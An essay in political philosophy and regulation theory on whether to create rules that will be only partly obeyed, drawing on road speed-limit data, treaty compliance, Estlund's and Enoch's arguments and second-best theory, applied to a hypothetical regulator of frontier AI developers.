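# Why build regulatory institutions whose rules will be only partly obeyed

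## Rules, institutions and degrees of compliance

Regulation is a public authority's use of standing rules to try to steer what people or firms do. Almost no regulation is fully obeyed. Drivers speed, traders under-report their income, factories exceed their discharge permits, and legislators know this when they vote. The question of when it makes sense to create the rules anyway belongs partly to law and political science, which study how rules affect behaviour, and partly to political philosophy, which deals with what people owe each other when some will not do their share.

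This question now arises in artificial intelligence. Legislatures have begun to write rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, for frontier AI developers, the small number of companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would create a regulator for these companies and require them to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and report the results. Every member expects some developers to evade the law, perhaps by testing carelessly or moving the work abroad. Is that a reason to vote against the bill?

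A regulator may cost a lot and prevent little harm if the companies that evade its rules are the ones whose models carry most of the danger. But expecting some evasion does not by itself settle whether the regulator is worth building, and a few definitions help to show why.

### Compliance and effectiveness

A rule is a general requirement that a class of people do or not do something. A regulatory institution is a set of rules and a body that monitors conduct, interprets the rules when their meaning is unclear, and enforces them. Compliance means doing what a rule requires. Effectiveness is how much a rule reduces the problem it addresses, compared with having no rule. Depth is how far a rule requires people to depart from what they would otherwise do.

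It is tempting to read effectiveness off compliance, and the legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argued that students of treaties had done so too readily. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. On the official figures compliance was nearly perfect, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Economic collapse in the former Soviet states had a similar result for many environmental treaties: factories closed, pollution fell, and governments found themselves in full compliance with commitments they had done nothing to carry out. (Raustiala himself measures effectiveness by desired changes in behaviour, a more modest test than reduction of the underlying problem, because so many other causes act on the problem that analysts often cannot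 separate them.)

These treaties contained commitments that scholars of international relations call "shallow". Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example. The protocol measured each country's cuts against its emissions in 1990. The Soviet economy collapsed a year later, so by the time Russia ratified the protocol, it had already made huge reductions for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

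Treaties are especially likely to contain rules that are easy to obey, because no state is bound without its consent and governments tend to write obligations they can meet. A domestic legislature can impose rules on an unwilling minority, so it can make more demanding rules but should expect more people to break them. A safety standard that a company writes for itself is closer to a treaty, so perfect compliance with it is weak evidence that the standard has done any good.

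Speed limits also show that a rule's compliance rate does not measure its effect. Everyone would obey a 150mph limit on a village street, but it would slow nobody down. In September 2023, Wales introduced a default 20mph limit on restricted roads, mostly streets in built-up areas where the limit had been 30mph. According to Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025), 46.0 per cent of vehicles on the monitored roads were still travelling faster than 24mph in the winter of 2024/25, and another 38.6 per cent were doing between 20 and 24mph, leaving only about 15 per cent below 20mph. Yet the mean speed had fallen from 28.7mph to 24.9mph, and the share of vehicles at 35mph or more had dropped from 10.4 to 3.9 per cent.

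Slower traffic should mean fewer injuries. A British study from 2000, which Transport for Wales cites, associated each 1mph reduction in mean urban speed with 2 to 7 per cent fewer collisions, or 7 to 24 per cent fewer for a 3.8mph drop. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compared four-quarter averages from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024, combining 20mph and 30mph roads so that the same streets were counted before and after. Collisions on these roads fell by 22.5 per cent in Wales, near the top of the predicted range, and by 4.7 per cent in England. Casualties fell by 23.8 per cent in Wales and 5.2 per cent in England, but rose slightly in Scotland.

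The comparison with England and Scotland matters more than the Welsh figure alone, since judging whether the limit worked means estimating what would have happened without it. The comparison is not conclusive. Transport for Wales wants at least three years of collision data after the change before anyone judges the policy, and the full evaluation runs to 2029. The most recent figures also show a fall. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* reports that casualties on these roads in April to June 2026 were 35 per cent below the same quarter of 2023. Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026) gives the counts, 378 against 584, and includes the statisticians' warnings that the data are provisional, that single quarters vary with traffic and weather, and that casualties had already been declining for a decade. Some of the 35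 per cent fall would have happened without the new limit, but the gap between Wales and its neighbours makes it unlikely that all of it would have.

The plan for the Welsh 20mph limit allowed for partial compliance. A task force advised in 2020 that the limit would bring benefits even if average speeds stayed above 20mph, because, in words the Welsh Government (2024) later repeated, "any speed reduction leads to a positive outcome". A legislator who insisted that nearly everyone obey would have voted against the limit, and on the evidence so far would probably have been wrong.

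In the 1990s Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Raustiala reports that most residents drove much as before, which suggests that habit and road conditions had produced much of the restraint credited to the law. But in the first months the share of motorists driving above 80mph rose from 2 to 5 per cent, many of them visitors from other states. The old limit had evidently restrained a few drivers a great deal and had little effect on the rest, a difference that no compliance rate would have shown.

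Disobedience alone cannot show that a rule is useless. International lawyers call the mistake of judging a law worthless because it is sometimes breached the "Perfect Compliance Fallacy", a phrase Meyer takes from Peter Spiro. Meyer adds that governments sometimes join a treaty knowing they will fall short of it, because they want the resulting pressure on themselves or their successors.

### How many disobey, by how much, and in what way

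Partial compliance is any state in which some of those bound by a rule break it or obey only part of it. This definition combines how many people obey with how closely each person follows the rule, although the two can change independently.

The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that 43 per cent of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024. Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024*, which draws on the same survey, reports that only 4 per cent exceeded it by more than 10mph. Most of the drivers who broke the law therefore came fairly close to obeying it. Compliance rates also depend on the threshold officials choose. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* notes that Welsh monitoring counts anyone driving at or below 24mph as complying with a 20mph limit, so a road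 can have a compliance rate of 54 per cent when some 15 per cent of vehicles travel below the limit.

Approximate compliance is partial compliance that is close to full. A population can reach it if most members comply fully or if all members comply with most of what is required. Suppose ten AI developers must each run the same ten safety tests. If nine developers run every test and the tenth runs none, a regulator could report 90 per cent compliance. It could report the same figure if all ten skip the most expensive test and run the other nine. In the first case one company's models go unexamined, and in the second no company's models get the test that may matter most. The percentage doesn't show which case is worse, because that depends on where the danger lies.

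People also disobey in different ways, which leave different traces. The mildest is to stay outside the regime, which is not strictly a breach. The United States signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity but has not ratified it, so it has no obligations under the treaty to break. Its conduct can still affect the treaty's success.

Los Angeles openly violated US federal air-quality standards for decades, and its own monitors recorded the violations. Such violations do not necessarily mean that a law has failed. Raustiala reports that in the late 1980s the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on as many as 180 days a year, and that by 1999 the estimate was under 60. Other causes may have contributed, but few people would credit them with the whole improvement. He writes that widespread non-compliance in American environmental law is "not anomalous but anticipated", and that the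 regulator and the city or firm use the extent of the shortfall as the starting point for bargaining.

Hidden violations are more damaging because they corrupt the information that such bargaining depends on. Evidence emerged in the 1990s that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its whale-catch data to appear to be within the quotas, which it may have exceeded substantially. The whaling treaties' nearly perfect compliance record was therefore partly false.

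A company can also follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, which is called formal compliance. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to publish a plan for managing severe risks, and one developer publishes a careful plan that its engineers never read. That developer has complied with the law without making its models any safer.

The last form arises only where those subject to a standard can also rewrite it. Suppose a developer has promised in its own policy to stop work on any model that reaches a certain level of capability. As its newest model approaches that level, the company revises the policy to set a higher one. The company has always complied with the policy in force at the time, but the policy never constrains it.

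These differences affect how far a compliance rate can be trusted. The rate measures open breach reasonably well but misses hidden breach. It excludes outsiders, and it counts both the unread plan and the rewritten promise as compliance. A published rate of 95 per cent may therefore reflect anything from real success to empty paperwork. The remedies also differ. A regulator can fine a firm for an open violation, but it cannot fine a firm for filing exactly the document the law required, because the fault then lies in how the law was drafted.

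### Strict and partial compliance in political philosophy

Philosophers came to the same subject through the theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls distinguished two inquiries. Strict compliance theory studies which principles should govern a society whose institutions are just and whose members all do what justice requires of them. Partial compliance theory studies how to deal with injustice, including topics such as punishment and civil disobedience. Rawls conceded that the problems of partial compliance are more pressing, but he gave most of his attention to strict compliance. According to Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, his reason was that only the study of strict compliance gives a systematic grasp of those problems. This reasoning has some merit, because nobody can identify a breach, or say how serious it is, without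 some account of full compliance.

The obvious objection is that practical lawmaking does not assume full compliance. *Why Strict Compliance?* (May 2021) illustrates this objection with tax codes, highway speed limits and workplace safety regulations, since an argument for any of them should not presume that everyone will comply once the rules are in force. A treasury that set its rates assuming every taxpayer would file an honest return would run short of money. Valentini records a related complaint from Rawls's critics, that a theory of full compliance allows people to recognise wrongdoing but gives no guidance on how to respond to it.

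The economist Amartya Sen went further and denied that the ideal case is needed at all. He argued that choosing well means comparing the available options, just as we can learn whether Kanchenjunga is higher than Mont Blanc without identifying the world's highest mountain. On this view, the parliament debating an AI regulator should compare a regulator that some developers evade with no regulator, or with a differently designed one, without considering a perfectly obeyed one.

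John Simmons, defending Rawls, replied that a reform which looks better today may be a dead end, so reformers need to know their long-term goal. He also held that non-compliance makes it harder to compare rival conceptions of justice. May doubts both replies. He argues that anyone comparing options sensibly already looks some way ahead, and that a high likelihood of people flouting a proposed set of institutions may well count against it as a guide to action.

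May nonetheless thinks Rawls was right to begin where he did, for a different reason. May uses the example of a train's quiet carriage. The basic rule (sit quietly, make no calls) describes what passengers owe one another when all of them follow it. Rules about how passengers may respond to someone who insists on making calls are secondary, because a sanction makes sense only as a response to the breach of a prior duty. It is unfair of the caller to take advantage of the others' silence, judged by terms that would be fair if everyone observed them.

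This defence is persuasive within its scope and compatible with the objection from tax codes. It concerns how to work out what the members of a cooperative scheme may demand of each other, not whether to set up a particular agency next year, given what those it regulates will probably do. For the AI regulator, assuming strict compliance helps to determine what each developer owes the others and the public, while the forecast of evasion bears on whether the agency is worth having.

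Philosophers offer no single principle for answering that second question. Valentini gives the example of a rich woman in an unjust society where others give nothing. By giving more than her fair share, she can lift many more people out of poverty and so make up for some of what others fail to do. Valentini contrasts her with a man whose lone protest against an unjust imprisonment would achieve nothing, because only a crowd could get the sentence revoked. Valentini tentatively concludes that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power, and that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances.

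A forecast of disobedience can therefore change what people should do. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that a duty to build an institution and obey it does not by itself include a duty to build it, so anyone who favours an institution that some will disobey needs an argument based on the conduct they expect. One such argument relies on approximate compliance, since a rule may keep most of its benefit if obedience is close enough to full. Another relies on expressive value, the value a public rule may have because of what it declares, whether or not it changes conduct.

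## Whether a duty to build and obey an institution is a duty to build it

Estlund's claim about building and obeying conflicts with the natural inference that if society ought to have a body that checks dangerous AI models, and the companies ought to obey it, then society ought at least to create the body, whatever the companies do afterwards. Philosophers have examined that inference mostly through a story about an unreliable academic.

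### Professor Procrastinate

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, retells a story that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept a journal's invitation to review a book and to write the review. He is able to do both, but he is the sort of person who would accept, put the work off and never write it. Should he accept?

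Suppose the journal gains 10 if he accepts and writes the review, 6 if he declines, because it can ask someone else, and nothing if he accepts and then doesn't write it. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he won't write it, and the journal will gain nothing. Jackson and Pargetter concluded that he ought not to accept. They also held that he ought to accept and write the review, and they denied that these two claims conflict.

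Estlund applies the story to a whole society. Suppose a society ought to build a certain institution and comply with it, and suppose its members will not comply. Ought the society to build the institution? The argument that it should has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Society ought to build the institution and comply with it.
2. Anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.
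3. Therefore society ought to build the institution.

Logicians express premise 2 by saying that "ought" distributes over "and". If O stands for "it ought to be the case that", the premise is that O(build and comply) implies O(build). The argument doesn't use the forecast of non-compliance, so if it worked, it would work even for an institution that everyone was going to ignore.

Premise 2 can also be used to argue against the ideal itself. The argument starts from the claim that society ought not to build the institution, since nobody will comply. But if society ought to build and comply, then it ought to build. So it cannot be true that society ought to build and comply. This is the argument Estlund mainly wants to block, because it would let us reject a standard of behaviour just because people won't meet it. If it worked, AI developers could escape a duty to submit to inspection by making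 it plain that they would cheat.

A surgical example puts pressure on the premise. A surgeon ought to cut a patient open and stitch the wound afterwards. She will not stitch, perhaps because she means to leave early. If "ought" distributed over "and", she would have a duty to make the cut, and by doing her duty she would kill the patient. The cut was worth making only if the stitches followed. Estlund makes the same point with steak sauce, which is good to have with a steak but not necessarily good to have without one. (Economists know the general pattern, in which losing one part of a package throws the value of the other parts into doubt, as the problem of the second best.)

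If the premise fails, the combined duty to build and comply leaves open whether society ought to build. Answering that question requires some other consideration.

### Actualism and possibilism

Possibilists would object to this use of the surgeon example. They hold that a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her. The surgeon could cut and stitch, so on their view she ought to cut, and her wrong is failing to stitch. Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter hold that a person ought to do whatever will turn out best given what will actually happen, including her own later failures. An actualist would tell the surgeon, who will not stitch, to leave the patient alone.

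Both views have an uncomfortable result. Possibilism implies that one should make a cut that will kill someone. Actualism seems to excuse people from a duty because of their own vices, since the lazy professor need not accept work that a more conscientious colleague would have to accept. An actualist can soften this objection by replying that the professor still violates the larger duty to accept and write, and so is still to blame.

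If we treat a society as a single agent, possibilism implies that it should build the institution however few people will obey, because building is part of the best thing it could do. Actualism implies that it should compare the institution as it will really operate with what will happen without it. An actualist can therefore support an institution that some people disobey. Suppose having no regulator is worth zero, and a regulator would be worth 10 if all developers obeyed it and 3 if half did. If none did, it would be worth minus 4, since it would still cost money and might give the public false comfort. An actualist would build the regulator if half the developers were going to obey, but not if none were.

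Estlund takes neither side. In the 2011 article he claims only that a duty to do A and B does not entail a duty to do A. The professor, or the society, might still have a duty to do A for some other reason. This neutrality is a little strained, because a possibilist will usually say that anyone who ought to follow a course of action ought to take each step of it. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) describes how he handled the problem in chapter 8 of his book *Utopophobia* (2020). He argues there that his case can be put in either side's terms, and then adopts the actualist formulation, on which a duty to build does not follow from a duty to build and obey.

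The chapter is about what Estlund calls concessive requirements, which arise only because someone will wrongly fail to do something else. The professor's duty to decline, if he has one, is concessive, and it disappears if he is going to write the review. His duty to accept and write holds whether or not he fulfils it. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) calls this asymmetry the primacy of the non-concessive.

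Primacy in this sense does not make concessive requirements optional or second-rate. Estlund (2017) argues in *Prime Justice* that, given that the professor will not write, there is nothing more fully right he should have done than decline. It is likewise right for a society to build whatever institutions its members' expected misbehaviour calls for. Much of everyday morality has this form. For instance, it is wrong to leave a borrowed bicycle unlocked, because there are thieves.

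A harder case, which Estlund mentions in a note, is torture warrants. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz says he generally opposes torture, but he asks whether, if officials would in fact use it to stop an imminent mass attack, it would be better to require a warrant, so that there are records and someone is accountable. A warrant system would leave the prohibition on torture in place. It might reduce the amount of torture or make torture respectable, and we can't find out which by analyzing the word "ought".

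Expected wrongdoing can even be the main reason for building an institution. In the article *Utopophobia* (2014), which shares its title with the later book, Estlund considers schemes that let victims of injustice claim compensation. A society of very impartial people might do better without these schemes, because they may encourage people to think like victims in order to collect, but lacking them might be a disaster in a society of ordinarily selfish people. Much of a regulator's work has the same justification. If every developer tested its models honestly and reported the results, a body that audited the tests would have little to do.

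### The Carens Market

Estlund's main example of an institution that people might have a duty to build and obey, but no duty to build, comes from the political theorist Joseph Carens. In the Carens Market, people earn money as usual, and taxes then make everyone's income equal. Citizens have a duty to earn as much as they can before tax, although they know they will keep no more than anyone else. If they all did so, the society would combine equality with individual freedom and the efficiency of a market.

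If people did not comply with Carens's scheme, it would probably go badly, because those who gained nothing from extra work would do less of it and leave less income to share. Estlund accepts that such a forecast may be a good reason not to introduce the scheme, and says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. But Carens was not proposing to introduce his market in any existing society. Estlund therefore distinguishes institutional proposals, which recommend putting arrangements in place, from institutional principles, which describe arrangements as part of a larger standard, such as one that requires people both to build them and to comply with them. A forecast of non-compliance can defeat a proposal without counting against the principle.

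The principle would fail if people were unable to comply, since Estlund grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. But he denies that predicting people won't comply shows that they can't. He says he will never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, for example, although he easily could. He also denies that people are unable to act just because they cannot bring themselves to do it. A man who dumps his household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to dispose of it properly still has a duty to do so, and this would remain true of each person even if everyone had the same excuse.

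Estlund counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this standard, a developer with the staff and money to run a safety test is able to run it, even if commercial pressure means it never will. A developer ordered to prove that its model can never cause harm may fail however hard it tries. It would then have a good excuse, and the rule would be at fault.

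The Carens Market is a slightly awkward example because its duty may be too demanding for anyone. The political theorist Donald Moon objected that a composer of great but unappreciated music would be failing in her social duty. Carens later settled for a duty to contribute to the common good, though not necessarily as much as one can. Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that the original duty was too demanding. His distinction doesn't depend on the Carens Market, since any institution worth having only when people do their part would illustrate it as well.

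In a later exchange, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood points out that a state can often set up an institution whether or not anyone will comply with it, so proposing one need not be wildly unrealistic. Estlund answers that this ability does not show that setting it up has any value. He argues that someone who proposes an institution implies that the conditions that would make it worthwhile, such as "sufficient compliance", are likely to hold. He also allows that when people will in fact comply, there may be a duty to build the institution, separate from the duty to build and obey it.

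He does not say how much compliance is enough, and the answer must vary between institutions. The 20mph limit in Wales slowed traffic even though most drivers on the monitored roads still exceeded it, so fairly low compliance was enough for that rule.

### When one party builds and another disobeys

A parliament that creates a regulator faces a different problem from Professor Procrastinate, who fails to do what he himself agreed to do. The parliament mostly has to worry about failures by other people.

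Estlund divides the surgeon's job between two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless someone cuts him open and stitches him up. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because no one will stitch, and Patch should not stitch, because there will be no incision. Neither seems to breach a duty by staying away, yet many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient.

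To explain this, Estlund proposes a "plural requirement", which applies to a combination of acts and not to any single agent. Under this requirement, Patch has a duty to stitch if Slice cuts, Slice has a duty to cut if Patch stitches, and it ought to be the case that both act. Without the last condition, the doctors could satisfy the requirement by both playing golf instead.

A similar deadlock can arise in politics when legislators do nothing because firms would ignore a law and firms do nothing because there is no law. But legislators act first, and unlike Slice, they can often act without making anyone worse off. Once a law exists, a developer that cheats is plainly at fault for breaking its own duty, but that doesn't settle whether passing the law was a good idea.

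In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) thinks that Estlund's defence of high standards misses what worries most people about unrealistic politics. He gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant who decides whether to accept invitations for him. The professor cannot excuse himself by saying that he won't do the work, but the assistant, who knows that he won't, ought to decline. So one agent's expected failure can change what another ought to do, even though it does not excuse the first. Likewise, citizens who are too selfish for some socialist scheme cannot use their selfishness as an excuse, but a state deciding whether to introduce the scheme would be unwise to ignore it.

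Enoch generalises this into a principle he calls Merely Circumstances. In deciding how to treat someone, an agent should take the expected conduct of third parties into account like any other fact about the situation, and whether that conduct is wrong makes no difference in itself. His example is a child drowning in a swimming pool. A bystander who can swim may have no duty to jump in if a lifeguard is there to do it, but has one if the lifeguard is going to stand and watch. It would be strange for the bystander to ask whether the lifeguard was violating a moral norm, since all that matters is that the child needs help and nobody else will give it.

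Someone else's expected failure can reduce what a person ought to do, as it does for the professor's assistant, or increase it, as it does for the bystander at the pool. If some AI developers are going to neglect safety, their neglect may make a weak regulator useless, or it may be the reason the public needs one.

Enoch restricts Merely Circumstances to third parties. A parliament considering whether a regulator would protect the public can treat expected evasion much as it would treat bad weather, but a regulator deciding whether to punish a firm cannot, because punishment depends on whether the firm did something wrong. The philosopher Liam Murphy rejects the principle for duties of beneficence, such as giving to famine relief, because he thinks it unfair for people who do their share to make up for those who don't. Enoch replies that this unfairness concerns relations among the givers,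 and that it is a much weaker justification to offer someone in desperate need.

Estlund largely agrees with Enoch. He accepts that it would be ill-founded to propose institutions that people are unlikely to comply with, and that decent people should take account of violations by others. He objects only to treating such questions as the heart of political philosophy. The two also use "concessive" differently. Enoch applies it only to an agent's response to her own failings, so in his terms the assistant and the bystander face ordinary duties in unfortunate circumstances. Estlund applies it to the institutions a society should have given that its members will behave badly.

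The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord object more generally that a theory of justice must take account of what people might willingly do, and that assuming actual conditions away is no less arbitrary than including them. Estlund replies that anyone who builds some wrongdoing into a standard of justice has to choose how much, and that no level is an obvious choice. If the actual level were chosen, even the institutions best suited to a population of vicious and incurable racists would count as just.

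Brennan and Sayre-McCord also complain that such a theory is hopelessly uninformative for people in imperfect circumstances. Estlund compares his standard to the advice to save for retirement from the beginning. That advice does not tell someone who has failed to save what to do now (perhaps save more than before), but it was still good advice. He seems right that a standard can be sound without covering what to do after a breach. A parliament, though, is like the person who has not saved, and it needs the further advice. It at least does not have to assume an arbitrary level of wrongdoing, because, as Estlund notes in *Prime Justice*, a community facing an actual decision works from the facts so far as it can discover them.

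What the parliament does may change those facts. Enoch warns that taking other people's non-compliance as given may sometimes encourage it. If developers knew that parliament would drop any bill they seemed likely to evade, they would have a reason to look unreliable. Enoch regards this as one more consequence to weigh. It may sometimes be worth acting as though people will comply, even when they probably won't, because doing so makes them more likely to comply later. He finds hints of his argument about multiple agents in earlier work, especially by the philosopher David Schmidtz.

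### How far regulation resembles the professor's case

The body that makes a regulation is usually not the one that breaks it, so the dispute between actualists and possibilists matters much less here. A possibilist asks about the best course of action open to the agent, and parliament cannot run the developers' safety tests for them. It can only pass a law with the enforcement powers it chooses and see how they respond. A possibilist therefore has little more reason than an actualist to judge the law by what would happen if everyone obeyed it.

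Actualists and possibilists may disagree again when the failure would be parliament's own. If parliament is about to create an inspectorate that it will later refuse to fund, it is in Professor Procrastinate's position, and the two sides may disagree about whether it should create the inspectorate at all. A company that writes itself a safety policy it will not keep is in the same position. Other cases are mixed, because the companies that will be subject to a rule help to draft it. Enoch calls agents connected in this way "entangled". He doubts that anything general and informative can be said about them, except that we should separate the questions and proceed carefully.

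Another difference is that the professor either writes the review or does not, whereas people can obey a regulation to different degrees, and lawmakers can sometimes adjust the rule to allow for the disobedience they expect. Enoch imagines a road on which the best maximum speed, all things considered, is 110 kilometres per hour. If drivers are likely to exceed any limit by about 10 per cent, it may be better to set the limit at 100, so that they drive at about 110. The expected disobedience is a reason to lower the limit but no reason to abolish it. Some rules, however, are more like the surgery. If ten laboratories agree to keep a dangerous method secret, a leak from one may undo the work of the other nine.

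Building an institution can also change how many people obey. In Jackson and Pargetter's story, the professor will not write the review whatever happens, and accepting the invitation does not improve his habits. A law, by contrast, can come with inspections and fines. Estlund observes that when threats and incentives change, people can often do what they seemed unable to bring themselves to do. He adds that not every effective threat is permissible, and that cutting off thieves' hands would be wrong even if it ended theft.

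A law can affect conduct more mildly, by telling people what their part is. In a criticism of Estlund, the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska imagines two strangers in separate rooms, each facing 1,000 numbered buttons. They will save someone's life only if both press the same number, and neither knows which the other will choose. Estlund agrees with her that they are unable to save him. The golfing doctors, Slice and Patch, are able to save their patient, he says, because each knows exactly what to do. Some developers may be more like the strangers, in that they would join a common scheme for testing models if they knew which tests the others were running. For them, a published standard would be like a mark on one of the buttons, and their failure to coordinate before the law would be poor evidence of how they would behave after it.

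Parliament therefore needs to forecast how many developers would obey, and how fully, if this regulator existed with these powers. A supporter of the bill then has to show that the regulator would do enough good at that level of obedience, or that it would be worth having for some reason that does not depend on obedience. Showing that everyone ought to obey a good regulator is not enough, but the case can still succeed if some developers are expected to cheat.

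## How much of a rule's benefit survives when some disobey

Supporters of the bill have a reply to colleagues who expect cheating. Most developers will obey, they can say, so the public will get most of the protection that it would get if all of them did. This argument from approximate compliance has three premises:

1. If parliament makes the rule, compliance will be close to full.
2. The rule's benefit falls roughly in step with compliance, so a little disobedience loses only a little of the benefit.
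3. Those who disobey do not leave the public worse off than it would be with no rule.

If all three are true, the rule will do most of the good that full obedience would bring. Whether it is worth having also depends on its cost. If a regulator costs 2 to run and would prevent harm worth 10 under full obedience, it is worth having as long as it achieves more than a fifth of that benefit.

### How near to full compliance a rule is likely to come

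Forecasts of near-full compliance are often wrong, as the Welsh 20mph limit showed. But most rules don't need near-full compliance. If a rule's benefit falls in proportion to compliance, a rule that half of firms obey keeps half its benefit, which may be enough. High compliance is essential only where the benefit drops steeply as people start to disobey.

A single refusal also lowers the compliance rate more when a rule binds fewer firms. A law that binds 10,000 factories could easily reach 97 per cent compliance, but if one of five AI developers refuses, the rate falls to 80 per cent. That figure also counts every developer equally. If the one that refuses trains half of the most capable models, the rule covers only half of the activity it was meant to govern. Enforcement can raise compliance, at a cost, but a supporter still needs to know what effect the remaining disobedience would have.

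### The theory of the second best

Economists have had reason since 1956 to doubt the common-sense premise that if full obedience to a rule is best, nearly full obedience is nearly best. That year Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, then at the London School of Economics, published "The General Theory of Second Best", about what to do when one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, illustrates the idea with a cook who sets out to make a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. The cook should make something else or go to a bakery rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

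The theorem came out of the economics of prices. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, explains it with an economy that produces only apples, bananas and coconuts. One more pound of apples costs $3 to produce, one more pound of bananas $1, and one more coconut $1.50. If sellers charge these amounts, no other mix of fruit could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If a monopolist takes over the coconut trade and charges $3, a coconut costs shoppers as much as a pound of apples, although growers could produce two coconuts with the resources that go into that pound. People then buy too few coconuts, and everyone could gain if growers moved some resources from apples to coconuts.

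If nobody can break the monopoly, the rule "sell at cost" no longer picks out the best price for the other sellers, even though following it would keep two of the three prices right. If apples sold for $6, shoppers would weigh them correctly against coconuts but wrongly against bananas, so the best price for apples may well lie between $3 and $6. Lancaster's own illustration, which Gradoz reports, had one competitive industry, one monopoly that nobody could change, and one regulated monopoly, which should generally have charged more than cost.

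Suppose now that "sell at cost" is a law, and that without it all three sellers would charge double, which is $6, $2 and $3. These prices are high, but they stand in the same ratio as the costs, so shoppers still choose correctly among the fruits. If all three sellers obey the law, the ratios are right again. If only the apple and banana sellers obey, coconuts stay at $3 while the other prices halve, and the ratios are wrong. By this measure two-thirds compliance is worse than none. (The example ignores who pockets the extra money and whether high prices affect how much people work, and either could reverse the result.)

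Lipsey and Lancaster proved more generally that, in maximising any quantity, if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". Wiens (2019) sets out the steps in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Let F be the value of a combination of n quantities, and let G describe the limits on having them all at once. Let F₁ be the extra value from a small increase in quantity 1, and G₁ how much of what the limits allow that increase uses up, and so on for the others. At the best attainable combination, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every quantity i, which means that two quantities can replace each other at the same rate in value as in production. Now suppose an obstacle makes this equality fail for one pair, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. In the new solution, the conditions for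 all the other pairs contain an additional factor, which equals 1 only in special cases.

The most useful exception is when each quantity contributes to the total separately. Hammerton and Patra adapt an example of Estlund's in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes has a rub for the ankle and drops for the eyes. If the pharmacy runs out of drops, the patient should still use the rub. Another patient has one pill for a dangerous heart condition and a second to control the first one's severe side effects. If either pill is missing, taking the other may be a bad idea. The two pills interact, so one alone may give much less than half the benefit of both.

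### What Goodin and Wiens infer about approximating an ideal

The political philosopher Robert Goodin applied the theorem to politics. Suppose your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce and the dealer has none. You might prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which matches the ideal in no respect, to a new silver Ford, which matches it in two respects out of three. Goodin inferred that a society that cannot realise all its ideals together should not assume it does better by realising more of them, or each of them more fully. He thought the underlying values stayed the same and only the institutions for pursuing them had to change with circumstances. He later added that if any condition assumed by a theory of the ideal society is missing, all of the theory's prescriptions may need to change.

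Wiens thinks this last step misreads the proof. In the fruit economy, the theorem applies when one of the derived conditions about prices fails, not merely when a background assumption of the model, such as perfect information, is false. By the same reasoning, the theorem does not apply just because real citizens are less fair-minded than Rawls supposed. But if one of Rawls's principles of justice will go unsatisfied, it no longer follows that society should satisfy as many of the others as it can. Steps towards an ideal that nobody will reach may improve nothing, and Wiens concludes that anyone who recommends them has to study the causes at work as well as describe the ideal.

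In the later article Wiens narrows the warning further. He imagines scoring societies from 0 to 1 on freedom, equality and security, multiplying the three scores, and assuming that more of one eventually means less of another. With the limits he chooses, the best society scores about 0.67 on freedom and 0.76 on each of the others. If something caps equality at 0.6, the best response is to leave freedom where it is and raise security to 0.96, much as one might guess. The best response is more surprising when an obstacle prevents the right balance between two values. If society can't reach the ideal ratio of freedom to security, it should also depart from the ideal ratio of freedom to equality, even though nothing prevents it from reaching that one.

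The theorem is a weaker objection to imperfect rules than it first appears. Hammerton and Patra complain that philosophers, Goodin among them, have treated a proof that approximation *can* fail as a proof that it does. They point out that the mathematics assumes quantities that vary smoothly, and the colour of a car is not such a quantity. They also defend approximation as a fallible rule of thumb for people who don't know exactly how value depends on its ingredients. Someone who has pills for two unrelated conditions and has lost the instructions can reasonably guess that taking one kind is better than taking neither. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* similarly objects that a result about ratios between competing quantities shows little about whether to stay close to an ideal in general.

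Opponents of the bill can't use the theorem to argue for doing nothing, either. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* responds to an economist's attempt to derive general advice for policymakers with poor information. It argues that no policy, including the status quo, enjoys a presumption in its favour. Each side has to explain how one firm's obedience affects the value of another's. For many rules this is easy to explain. For example, a factory that stops dumping mercury in a river does some good whatever its neighbours do.

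### Three benefit curves

A benefit curve plots the share of a rule's full benefit that results against the share of people who obey it. Such curves can be sorted using a classification from the economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Barrett groups global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them, partly by whether the total depends on everyone's combined effort, the single best effort, or the weakest link.

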